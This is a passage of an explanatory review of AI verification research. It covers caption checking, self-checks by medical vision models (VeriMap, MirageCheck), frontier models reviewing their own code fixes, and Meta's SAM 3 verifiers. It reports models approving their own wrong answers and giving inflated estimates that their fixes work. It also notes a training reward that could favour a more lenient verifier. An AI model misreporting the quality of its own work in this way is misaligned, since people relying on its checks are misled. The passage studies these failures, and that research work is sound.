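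The loop still left 39% of the rewritten sentences wrong. The results don't show how many of the 15% that were correct at the start stayed correct. If all of them did, the loop repaired 54% of the wrong sentences, and if none did, it repaired 72%.

The 15% is the share of flags that were wrong. Gordon and colleagues call it a "false positive rate", but it is not the false rejection rate, which this experiment doesn't measure. On PixelProse, a much larger set of model-written captions, 24% of the flagged sentences were correct before rewriting and 75% afterwards.

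### How certain people are

In these results, the human verdict counts as the truth, but people are often unsure whether an image shows what a sentence claims. They agree well with each other when they only have to compare texts. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), annotators decided whether a caption supported, contradicted or left out particular facts, and their chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.94.

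Agreement tends to be lower when people have to consult the image. In *ShellfishNet* (2026), two reviewers rated the visual accuracy of 200 captions of marine molluscs as 0, 1 or 2, and gave the same score to 66% of them. In *PoSh* (2025), students compared detailed image descriptions for mistakes, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.509. The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that reading the image is harder than reading the caption.

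*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) let people answer "uncertain" when auditing captions that vision-language models had written to replace the original web text in training data for image generators. A model split the captions into single claims, and seven unpaid volunteers made 217 judgments on 137 of them. The volunteers first checked whether the caption made the claim, with the image hidden. They then judged whether the image supported it, with the caption hidden.

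| Source of the captions | Judgments | Supported | Uncertain | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues' own set | 111 | 78.4% | 19.8% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 47 | 70.2% | 21.3% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| PixelProse | 39 | 59.0% | 23.1% | 15.4% |

In the remaining cases, the volunteers either said the claim wasn't visual or preferred not to answer. Overall, they answered "uncertain" 46 times and "no" only 9 times. Difficulty depended on the type of claim. In the researchers' own set, the volunteers accepted all 16 claims about camera angle and framing, but only 6 of 13 about lighting. At least 5 of the other 7 lighting judgments were "uncertain".

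Two AI judges could also mark claims as uncertain but rarely did. Their published rates imply that they were uncertain about roughly 1% and 2.5% of the claims in the researchers' own captions from the same source. The human sample had a different mix of claims, but neither model was uncertain about more than about 6% of any one type. Overconfidence seems at least as likely an explanation as an ability to settle cases that people can't. The audit can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because it compared the models with people only on 43 claims that had a settled human label. Agreement on those claims was about 85%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points.

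A binary label doesn't show how much the failure rate depends on how "uncertain" judgments are counted. In the researchers' own set, the share of judgments that count against a caption is 0% if "uncertain" is a pass and 20% if it is a failure. For PixelProse, the shares are 15% and 38%. If a caption matches only when everything it claims is visible, "uncertain" should count as a failure. Gordon and colleagues similarly group "neutral" with "contradiction".

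That choice is reasonable for a pass-or-fail judgment, but it loses information that a reviser needs. If the image shows eleven flamingos and the caption gives another number, the number should be corrected to eleven. If something hides the man's hands, the claim about them should be removed, since nobody can tell what the correct version would be. *VCap* gives such cases a separate verdict, "undecidable", which covers objects that are partly hidden, too blurred to make out or seen from an ambiguous angle.

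### Training a verifier without people

VNLI-Critique depends on people to label and explain real errors. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* avoids this with PROVE, a loop that assumes its starting captions are correct and has a model alter and repair them. As the "mutator", the model changes one object, attribute, count or relation in the caption, such as "red" to "blue". As the verifier, it judges whether the altered caption matches the image and explains its verdict. As the "repairer", it uses that explanation to correct the caption. Its verdicts on the altered caption, *y*₁, and the repaired one, *y*₂, are 1 for "matches" and 0 for "doesn't match".

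The two rewards are

*r*(mutator) = λ₁·1[*y*₁ = 1] + λ₂·1[*y*₂ = 0] − λ₃·(size of the edit)

*r*(repairer) = β₁·1[*y*₂ = 1] + β₂·1[*y*₁ ≠ *y*₂] − β₃·(amount of rewriting)

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the λs and βs are weights. The mutator's reward increases when the verifier misses the inserted error or rejects the repair. The repairer's reward increases when the verifier accepts the repair and when the verdict changes. All three roles share parameters, so training the mutator and repairer also changes the verifier.

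Neither reward depends on whether a verdict is correct for the image. If the mutator changes "dog" to "animal", the caption is still true and the verifier should accept it, but the mutator is rewarded as if the verifier had missed an error. The repairer would also look better if the verifier became more lenient. During training, the share of successful repairs rose from 36.0% to 62.7%, almost exactly in step with the share that the model itself accepted.

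Tests on outside data suggest that the verifier improved. With Qwen3.5-2B, a small vision-language model, the average score on four sets of caption tests rose from 83.2 to 86.9. A separate audit found that the verifier's accuracy rose by 7.8 points. Training the same model on a larger model's verdicts brought the average to 86.3, so PROVE's advantage over that simpler approach is small. Scores on three broader tests of image understanding fell.

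The method also needs outside supervision, since someone or something has to supply correct captions at the start. Its edits are more like the wrong nouns that Shekhar and colleagues planted than the subtle errors in long captions. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* also acknowledges that the model can reinforce its own perceptual mistakes, a common weakness of self-checks.

### Showing where the error is

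A reviewer who is told that the woman in a picture is holding a fan, not an umbrella, still has to find the fan in the image. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) introduces a test in which a model has to explain the mismatch between a sentence and an image and draw a box around the part of the image that shows it. People wrote the explanations and drew the boxes for about 35,000 training sentences and 5,600 test sentences, at roughly $0.30 each, and a second person reviewed each annotation.

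GPT-5-mini had selected the training pairs by giving them low scores for how well the image and text matched. Only 7.3% of the selected pairs had no error, so the model is an efficient way to find wrong captions for people to annotate, though this figure doesn't measure how many errors the model missed.

A model's box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the human one, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. GPT-5 reached an overlap of 0.3 in 34.1% of cases and 0.5 in only 17.4%. Qwen3-VL-30B was the best of the untrained models at the 0.5 threshold, reaching it in 22.8% of cases.

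GPT-5's and GPT-5-mini's explanations tied for the highest average score, 70 out of 100. But GPT-5 was also the grader, so this result may partly come from it grading its own answers too generously. GPT-5's lowest score, 58, was for sentences without errors. The small model InternVL3.5-8B scored 82 on those sentences but only 44 overall. GPT-5 may sometimes report errors that aren't there, and the smaller model may report too few.

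Training on the human annotations mainly improved the boxes. The share of boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5 rose from 12.1% to 30.2%, while the explanation score rose only from 54 to 58. The trained model locates errors better than GPT-5 but explains them less well. But about 70% of its boxes still have an overlap below 0.5, so a reviewer who looks only inside the box could easily miss the evidence.

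## When a vision model checks its own answers: the VeriMap study

Jin and colleagues directly tested whether models are too lenient when they grade their own answers, as GPT-5 may have been. Their May 2026 set of tests, VeriMap, pairs questions about medical images, such as X-rays and microscope slides, with reference answers.

### How the test works

The researchers took six open vision-language models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 are general models, while MedGemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision specialise in medicine. Each model answered questions from five medical datasets, which makes 30 combinations of model and dataset. The procedure for each question was:

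1. The model sees the image and the question and gives a short answer. The researchers freeze this answer, so nothing in the later steps can change it.
2. The same model sees the image, the question and the frozen answer in a fresh context, with no record of having written the answer. It returns "correct" or "incorrect" and a brief explanation.
3. A language model that doesn't see the image compares the frozen answer with the reference answer. This decides whether the self-check was right.

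An expert who repeated the third step for 100 answers agreed with the language model on 98 of them.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Phi-4 accepted 46% and HuatuoGPT-Vision 92%. The false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 combinations.

The published averages imply that the models also accepted about 81% of their correct answers, so a "correct" verdict is only weak evidence that an answer is right. In a sample the researchers used for a later experiment, about 41% of all answers were right. At the average acceptance rates, about 45% of the accepted answers would be right.

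Phi-4 had the lowest false acceptance rate, but it often accepted contradictory answers. After Phi-4 had accepted one answer, the researchers showed it a different answer to the same question about the same image. In 68 of these cases, the two answers were a plain "yes" and "no". Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of them.

### Separating own errors from leniency

A model that accepts most of its own errors may accept other models' errors just as often. To test this, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without identifying which model wrote each one. This produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers.

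They then fitted a statistical model that splits the odds of acceptance into separate parts:

log(odds of acceptance) = verifier's leniency + plausibility of the generator's errors + dataset + extra for own errors

It also allows for some questions and answers being easier to accept than others. The first term accounts for a verifier that passes nearly everything, including other models' errors. The second accounts for a generator whose wrong answers are convincing enough that all six verifiers accept them. The last term captures only the additional acceptance when the verifier and the generator are the same model.

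All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than comparable ones from other models. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 times as high for Lingshu when the answer was its own, and 8.53 times as high for MedGemma. These are ratios of odds, not probabilities, so the acceptance rates differ by less. A verifier that accepts 50% of comparable errors by other models would accept about 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53.

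The models may accept their own wrong answers because they miss the same errors when checking as when answering, or because they favour answers in their own style. If style is the reason, they should favour their own correct answers too. The VeriMap study tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones. So more than half of the effect seems to be a general preference for their own answers. The remaining 7.1 points are specific to errors, but they come largely from Gemma 4, where the difference was 26 points. For Phi-4, the difference went the other way, though it was within the margin of error.

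Whatever the cause, it is a reason to use a different model as the verifier, as Llama-4's trouble with its own captions also suggested. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, reached a similar conclusion for text, in a study of 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the "verifier gain":

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

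The gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the generator kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. For VeriMap's self-checks, the gain would be between 3 and 4 points at the average rates above. Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when models checked themselves, somewhat larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from another family. Checking helped most on mathematics and logic problems.

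They also found that models that solve more problems accept more of their own errors. One possible reason is that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3 outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors left in the final answer are then ones the model has already missed, so a second check is less likely to find them.

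### Looking at the image again

If the models accept errors because they rely too little on the image, making them rely on it more should help. Jin and colleagues first tested how much the verdicts depended on the image by swapping it for the most similar other image in the same dataset, usually one used for the same type of question. After the swap, 66.4% of the false acceptances and 70.4% of the correct acceptances remained. (Pooling all cases instead of averaging by model and dataset gives 74.3% and 79.6%.) The image clearly influenced some verdicts, but those verdicts were hardly more likely to be correct than the rest.

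This evidence is indirect because a similar image may show the same disease, and then the verdict should stay the same. A more direct test used images in which people had already marked the relevant area. Drawing that area on the image lowered acceptance by 7.6 points for wrong answers and 6.4 points for correct ones. Cropping the image to the area lowered acceptance more for correct answers (23.8 points) than for wrong ones (13.7 points). With only 194 cases, neither result is precise. Two published methods that strengthen the image's influence inside the model also reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but they rejected more correct answers and didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the plain check.

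### Answering again without seeing the first answer

The other obvious remedy is to hide the first answer so that it can't sway the verifier. The model answers the question again from scratch, and the check passes if the two answers agree. This failed because, when the first answer was known to be wrong, 79.0% of the new attempts repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new attempts were correct, and 16.0% were wrong in a different way. The method accepted about 90% of wrong answers, more than the plain self-check did.

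Much stronger models show the same pattern on text. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each question from a law school admission test five times. They missed few questions, but on those they missed, they usually chose the same wrong answer all five times. Taking the majority answer corrected GPT-5's answer on only 18 of 1,037 questions. Agreement between repeated attempts is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

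In a small experiment, Jin and colleagues asked five models to check claims about whether a marked area lay left or right of the image's centre, or above or below it. In some cases, they also gave the model a true coordinate of the area.

| Information given to the verifier | Attempts that gave a correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Image only | 48.3% |
| Image and a coordinate that doesn't settle the question | 44.3% |
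| Image and the coordinate that settles it | 57.3% |

Extra information helped only when it was relevant to the claim. Even when the models were given a number that settled the question, only about 60% of their readable verdicts were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Poor visual perception can't fully explain these errors, since this version of the task doesn't require vision.

### Five rounds of feedback

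Wrong verdicts do more harm if the model uses them to revise its answers. The researchers ran a five-round loop on 200 questions in each of the 30 combinations. In each round, the model judged its answer, received the verdict and explanation in a new context, and answered again.

Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop must have made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. The prompt's instruction to give "a corrected answer" even when the verdict was "correct" may have contributed to the drop.

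When the model accepted a wrong answer, it usually did so in the first round. Later rounds added only 9 to 15 percentage points to the share of wrong answers accepted at least once. More rounds give the model more chances to accept an error but little new information to help find it.

### MirageCheck: one visible difference at a time

Jin and colleagues propose a fix, MirageCheck, that replaces the general question "Is this answer correct?" with a narrow one about the image. It applies only to answers that the plain self-check has accepted, and the same model performs every step in a fresh context.

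Take an invented example. A chest X-ray shows a white patch in the patient's left lung. Asked which lung is affected, the model answered "the right lung" and then accepted its own answer. MirageCheck proceeds in three stages:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time it says "the left lung". It then turns the disagreement into a neutral question, without looking at the image: "On which side of the image is the white patch?"
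2. **Measure.** The model sees the image and this question, but neither of the two answers. It reports that the patch is on the right side of the image.
3. **Bind.** The model sees this report and the two answers in random order, but not the image, and picks the answer that the report supports. In a standard chest X-ray, the patient faces the viewer, so the right side of the image is the patient's left. The model picks "the left lung".

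MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance because the model did not pick the original answer. It uses the second answer only to find out what to look for, not as a vote. If Measure had reported the patch on the left side of the image, "the right lung" would have stayed accepted.

The example also shows how the method can fail. If the model does not account for the patient facing the viewer in the last stage, it will keep the wrong answer. If the original answer was correct, the same mistake will make the model reject it after correctly accepting it. If the second attempt repeats the first one's error, there is no disagreement to turn into a question. This should happen often, and the method's description does not explain how the first stage then finds an alternative.

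#### Gains and losses

Across the 30 combinations, MirageCheck reduced average false acceptance to 39.5%. (The paper's results by model average 44.8%, although the two figures should match.) Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a verifier that ignores the answer would score 50%. With MirageCheck, it rose from about 55% to 61%.

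The cost is clearest on one dataset, PMC-VQA, for which the researchers give both error rates:

| Check, on PMC-VQA | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-check | 72.5% | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Withdraw acceptance if a second attempt disagrees | 64.9% | 18.7% | 58.2% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% | 64.2% |

MirageCheck withdrew about 44% of the false acceptances, but also about a fifth of the correct ones. Random withdrawals would have removed similar shares of both groups, so the method distinguishes between them. It also does much more than catch disagreements between two attempts.

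MirageCheck's results are still weak in absolute terms. If 41% of answers are right at the start, the average rates imply that about half of the answers MirageCheck accepts are right, compared with about 45% for the plain check. The overall false rejection rate roughly doubles, from under 20% to over 35%, so if rejected answers go to people, they will have many more correct answers to read. On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, MirageCheck's balanced accuracy was 51.8%, slightly below the plain check's 52.0%.

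MirageCheck also needs about nine model calls per answer instead of one. The extra calls alone don't explain the gain, since a majority vote over nine plain self-checks did worse on the two datasets where the researchers tried it. Hiding the two answers in the second stage seems to help somewhat. When the model could see them while it examined the image, false acceptance rose by 3.0 points.

In the five-round loop, MirageCheck prevented the decline in accuracy but barely raised it, from 41.2% at the start to 41.3% at the end. The share of initially wrong answers that the verifier accepted at least once fell from 87.7% to 42.7%, though for MedGemma it rose on three of the five datasets. A better verifier can flag a wrong answer, but the generator still has to find the right one, which it already failed to do.

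### How far the results carry over

The false acceptance rate of self-checks varies with the type of image, so the 71% rate does not apply generally. When the researchers compared five models on samples of medical and everyday images, the rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on the everyday ones. The models would still accept many errors at that rate, but a "pass" would be considerably more useful. The comparison doesn't show why the rate is higher for medical images. The models may know less about medicine, or the questions may depend on smaller details.

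The models are also small, and VeriMap studies short answers instead of captions. A caption contains many claims, and checking each one separately would quickly increase the number of calls. MirageCheck can't help with questions that depend on something outside the image, such as the patient's history.

#### Frontier models as reviewers of their own code

Larger models don't necessarily detect their own errors. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models that were at the frontier in February 2026. Each model tried to fix 100 software problems. A fresh copy of the same model then read each fix, explored the code and estimated the probability that the fix worked. In a second version of the test, the reviewing copy had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

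As with the caption scores, an AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Fixes that worked | Average estimate, plain review | AUROC, plain review | AUROC, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The plain reviews were far too optimistic and hardly better than guessing at telling good fixes from bad ones. In one case, a reviewer gave an 85% chance of working to a one-line fix that looked sensible but had failed. The reviewer that had to find bugs noticed that a later part of the program would drop the new data anyway, and estimated 25%.

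Like MirageCheck, the instruction to find bugs gives the reviewer something specific to look for. It made all three models' estimates less inflated, but there is only weak evidence that it helped them tell good fixes from bad ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes by almost the same amount. The gains for the other two models could be due to chance, since there were only 100 tasks.

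The models did not consistently rate their own work higher either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own fixes 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference can't explain the overconfidence, which appeared in every combination. The reviewers could read the code but not run it. Running tests gives a reviewer evidence that didn't come from the generator's reasoning, so the results probably understate what self-checks of code can do in practice.

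#### Evidence in favour of self-checking

Frontier models do better at checking facts that someone else proposes. In a test using real facts, Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it got 50% right. When shown a score instead, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. So checking can be easier than answering, even for a strong model. But the wrong scores were altered versions of the right ones, not the model's own mistakes, and VeriMap suggests that this difference matters. More reasoning didn't improve the checks overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

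The source of an error, whether the researchers or the model itself, may explain much of the disagreement about whether models can correct themselves. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested could recover from at least some errors that researchers had inserted into its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared inserted errors with natural ones. They inserted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models on school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the final answer was right even though the reasoning still contained the error. When the models made their own errors, the results imply that the final answer was right in only about 7% to 11% of cases.

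We would expect this if a model corrects an error by redoing the step. A model that can add 3 and 4 correctly will get the step with the planted error right on a second try. When the model made the mistake itself, it is likely to repeat it, as it did with the medical images.

Other results suggest that models also fail to use knowledge they have. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models caught errors presented as someone else's work but left the same errors uncorrected in their own output. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" made a correction more likely. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a model tended strongly to approve its own answers, but that this tendency varied with where the answer came from. The model replaced plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o 75% of the time, and answers that belonged to a different question 99% of the time.

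Reasoning models also check themselves without being asked, but these checks seldom change the result. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Verification Dilemma* that 85% to 95% of the rechecks in mathematical reasoning only confirmed the earlier result. Most of those results may have been right, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But the researchers could skip many of the checks without losing accuracy, which shortened the reasoning by up to 20%.

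Training can improve self-checks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small models only to judge whether their own solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The models' accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose by 5 to 17 points. They also learned to solve problems about as well as models trained directly to solve them, with shorter reasoning. Training only on solving did not reliably improve judgment. However, the self-check training relied on reference answers, which a program compared with every solution to determine which verdicts were right. No program can look up the right answer for a caption, so people or another model would have to supply those verdicts.

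## Training AI verifiers on human verdicts: Meta's SAM 3

Meta collected millions of human verdicts on images. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used these verdicts to train two AI verifiers, which then took over much of the checking.

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, takes an image and a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every object that matches. Each outline covers the pixels of one object, so a photograph of three yellow school buses should produce three outlines, and a photograph with none should produce no outlines. The model can also follow objects through a short video.

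### From phrase to finished outlines

The training data for SAM 3 comes from a loop with six steps:

1. A model proposes phrases for an image. Some name things in the picture, and others are deliberately wrong.
2. SAM 3 outlines the objects that match each phrase. These outlines are pre-annotations.
3. In the *outline check*, a verifier accepts or rejects each outline. It should reject an outline that covers the wrong object, has holes or leaves out an important part.
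4. In the *completeness check*, a verifier looks at the accepted outlines and decides whether any matching object is still missing.
5. If something is missing, a person adds or edits outlines by clicking on the image. People can draw one outline around a group that is too dense to separate, and they can discard a phrase that is too vague.
6. Meta adds the results to the training data and retrains SAM 3 and, less often, the verifiers.

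In an invented example, a photograph shows an office with four computer monitors, and SAM 3 outlines three monitors and a window. The window fails the outline check. The image fails the completeness check because one monitor has no outline, so a person outlines the fourth monitor. If SAM 3 had outlined all four monitors and nothing else, and AI verifiers had done both checks correctly, nobody would have looked at the picture.

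The completeness check therefore also does the routing. Phrases that pass go straight into the dataset, and phrases that fail go to a person. (Some other systems send people the items on which models disagree.)

If the phrase is "typewriter" and the office has none, the outline check should reject any outline SAM 3 produces, such as one around a laptop. The completeness check then uses the image without outlines, and the only question is whether it contains a typewriter. This is the same as checking whether an image shows what a very short caption describes.

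### What people did in the four phases

| Phase | What models did | What people did | Added to the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposed phrases and outlines | Both checks and all corrections | 4.3 million image-phrase pairs |
| 2 | Also did many of the checks | The remaining checks and all corrections | 122 million image-phrase pairs |
| 3 | Did most of the checks | All corrections and some checks, including for new kinds of images | 19.5 million image-phrase pairs |
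| 4 (video) | Chose difficult clips, proposed phrases and outlines | All checks and corrections | 134,000 video-phrase pairs |

Phase 1 produced only about 3% of the image-phrase pairs, but it supplied the human verdicts Meta needed to train the first AI verifiers. Each person worked on only one of the two checks. SAM 3 didn't exist yet, so older models proposed the outlines.

In phase 2, Meta added "hard negatives", phrases that are wrong for the image but likely to fool SAM 3. If a picture shows a gray Siamese cat, a hard negative might be "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua". A program kept a phrase only if the current version of SAM 3 responded to it with an outline that overlapped enough with the real object. A verifier still had to confirm that the phrase was wrong, since there could be a tabby elsewhere in the picture.

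Hard negatives turned out to be very useful. Carion and colleagues score the model with

score = 100 × *F* × *M*

*F* measures how well the model's outlines match human ones when the object is present. *M* measures how well it distinguishes present from absent objects, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In an experiment with shorter training, increasing the number of hard negatives from 0 to 30 per image raised the score from 28.3 to 43.0. *F* barely changed, while *M* rose from 0.44 to 0.68. The finished SAM 3 scored 54.1, and people scored an estimated 72.8.

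In phase 4, people resumed the checking, this time for video. One person confirmed that the clip was usable, that the phrase made sense throughout it, and that the objects were hard to track but still possible to identify. Another removed wrong outlines, fixed poor ones and added missing ones. In a final round, people looked for anything still missing. Meta also ran single frames from the videos through the phase 3 loop as images.

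### Turning verdicts into verifiers

The AI verifiers are versions of Llama 3.2, an earlier Meta model that can read images and text. Each human verdict became a training example. The model received the image, the phrase, the outlines and a shortened version of the annotators' guidelines, and had to choose the same answer as the person.

For the outline check, the model gets two views of the image: a wide view with a box around the object and a close-up with the outline filled in. The instructions in *SAM 3* list five possible answers: "accept", "accept as text" for written words, "reject", "whole image" for phrases such as "outside", and "flag label" for offensive or sensitive phrases. The completeness check has six possible answers, including one for missing objects that are too crowded together to separate and one for vague phrases or cases where the annotator is unsure.

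The instructions for the completeness check include two overlapping rules for vague phrases. Under one, the verifier should accept the result, with "it" given as an example of a vague phrase. Under the other, the verifier should choose the "vague" option, with "gap" as the example. Some disagreement between verifiers may come from rules like these rather than from the images.

Meta first trained a common verifier on the combined data from both checks, more than 200 million examples. It then trained a separate version for each check on roughly 10 million high-quality human verdicts. The first stage also used results from the correction step, since an outline drawn by a person is an example of a good outline, and a finished correction is an example of a complete set of outlines. Phase 1 covered only 4.3 million pairs, so most of the 200 million examples probably came later.

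The human verdicts include many rejections, so the verifiers trained on wrong outlines labelled as wrong, unlike the models in Davidson and colleagues' experiment.

The resulting verifiers could improve SAM 3's answers as well as its training data. Carion and colleagues tested this by showing the completeness verifier an image with no outlines. The probability that something is missing is then the probability that the object is present:

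*P*(present) = 1 − *P*("accept" | image, phrase, no outlines)

Like VQAScore, this method uses the probability of an answer instead of the answer itself. Replacing SAM 3's own estimate of whether the object was there with that probability raised the score from 54.0 to 61.2. Removing the outlines that the outline verifier rejected raised it to 62.3. Together, the verifiers closed 44% of the gap between SAM 3 and people.

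The completeness verifier helped most with phrases that differ from a correct one by a single word, such as "red rose" for a picture of a pink rose. On test phrases of this kind, it raised the score from 54.2 to 71.1. It added only one point in crowded scenes, where the difficulty is more in finding and separating the objects. These results fit Lu and colleagues' finding that models gain more from a verifier of a different family than from checking themselves.

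### What the accuracy figures measure

Carion and colleagues also compared the AI verifiers with individual people:

| Check | People | AI verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Outline quality | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Completeness | 81.8% | 81.1% |

The AI verifier did better than human verifiers on outline quality in all seven parts of the test set. On completeness, it did better in two parts and worse in five, with the largest gap on everyday objects such as bunk beds (88.4% against 91.5% for humans).

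The researchers had no independent answer key, so they took items that several annotators had judged, set one person's verdict aside, and used the majority verdict of the others as the correct answer. They then measured how often the set-aside verdict and the AI verifier's verdict matched that majority. The AI verifier agreed with the majority on 77.7% of the outlines, but the share it judged correctly may be different.

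A verifier can beat individual people on this measure without being any better at reading images. If 70% of annotators would accept a certain kind of outline, and the majority verdict of three annotators serves as the reference, a verifier that always accepts such outlines will match the reference about 78% of the time. A randomly chosen person will match it only about 61% of the time. Training on millions of verdicts from many people should teach a model the most common answer, without any one person's slips or unusual strictness. If the 30% who would reject the outline are right, the verifier gets a better score for repeating a common mistake.

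People agreed with the majority on only three in four outlines, so the reference itself is uncertain. Some phrases have several reasonable readings. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. In one example, annotators disagreed about whether a vehicle was a Jeep.

Carion and colleagues scored annotations from three people who had outlined the same objects from scratch against each other. Randomly chosen pairs scored 55.5, and the pairs that agreed best for each phrase scored 76.2. The human score of 72.8 is based on this more generous method, though SAM 3 is also scored against whichever of the three annotations it matches best.

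The accuracy figures also combine false acceptances with false rejections, which have different consequences. If the completeness verifier rejects a complete set, a person spends time on an image that needed no work, but if it accepts an incomplete set, the error enters the training data unnoticed.

### Where the time saving comes from

To measure how much work the verifiers save, the researchers had the same images and phrases annotated in four ways. The phrases were specialised food and drink terms, and neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on that subject. The times are average seconds of human work per phrase.

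| Method | Object present | Object absent | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person outlines everything | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| A person starts from SAM 3's outlines | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| Full loop, people do both checks | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| Full loop, AI verifiers do both checks | 152 | 6 | 23 |

The weighted average reflects the fact that 88.5% of the phrases in Meta's main image dataset describe something that isn't in the picture:

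average = 0.115 × (time if present) + 0.885 × (time if absent)

When people do both checks, this gives 23.8 + 26.6, or about 50 seconds per phrase. With AI verifiers, it gives 17.5 + 5.3, or about 23 seconds. Of the 27.6 seconds saved, 21.2 (about 77%) come from confirming that an object is absent, and 6.3 come from phrases whose objects are present.

The difference makes sense because an absent object needs no outline, so the work ends when the verifier gives the right verdict. If the object is present and SAM 3 has missed part of it or one of several instances, a person still has to fix the outlines. The 6 seconds are an average over many phrases that take no human time and a few that take much longer. If each phrase that reaches a person takes about 70 seconds, as it did without the separate checks, then about one in twelve phrases for absent objects still reaches a person.

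The verifiers would save less time if fewer phrases described things missing from the picture. If half the phrases described something in the picture, the average time would fall from about 119 to 79 seconds, a reduction of a third instead of more than half. If all of them did, it would fall by 27%.

Meta chose the mix of phrases itself, and the AI verifiers made that mix practical. Confirming a hard negative took almost no human time, so Meta could collect huge numbers of them. The average time halved for Meta's dataset, but that saving depends on the mix and wouldn't carry over to a project that mostly needs new outlines. Similarly, a caption verifier would save a lot of time on captions that are already right, but much less on those that someone has to rewrite.

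The table also shows that splitting the work into two checks and a correction step cut the average time from 86 to 50 seconds, even with people doing all of it. This saved more seconds than replacing the human checkers with AI did, though a smaller percentage. The saving came entirely from cases where the object was absent from the image, probably because answering a multiple-choice question is quicker than opening an image to annotate it and finding nothing to outline. SAM 3's proposed outlines alone saved only about 4 seconds.

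These times don't include the work of producing the roughly 10 million verdicts that trained the verifiers. That work is easy to justify for a dataset of 146 million image-phrase pairs, but a project with a few thousand captions would do better to have people check them or to use an existing model as the verifier. The times would be shorter for ordinary phrases, since annotators often had to look up the food terms.

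### New subjects and video

The outline verifier usually matched people on new kinds of images without further training. The completeness verifier was usually worse than people at first and needed thousands of examples of the new kind to catch up.

This is probably because the outline check starts from an object SAM 3 has already found. To judge an outline labelled "kefir", a verifier has to decide whether that drink could be kefir, while judging completeness means searching the whole picture and recognising kefir in any glass or bottle. Claims of absence and exact counts in captions raise a similar problem, because the verifier has to know what the object would look like anywhere in the image.

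A few thousand examples is few next to 10 million, but someone has to produce them for each new subject and include cases that the verifier gets wrong. SAM 3 also performs poorly on specialised terms, such as aircraft types and medical vocabulary, and on unusual images, such as those from thermal cameras. More of its outlines in those areas would need correction even if the verifiers worked perfectly.

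Carion and colleagues found that, in video, having people check and correct SAM 3's proposals didn't save time compared with having them outline objects from scratch. The comparison involved no AI verifiers, and every phrase described something in the video.

| Method, video | Time per phrase | Objects outlined per phrase |
|---|---|---|
| A person starts from scratch | 2,307 seconds (38 minutes) | 2.52 |
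| People check and correct proposals | 3,221 seconds (54 minutes) | 2.76 |

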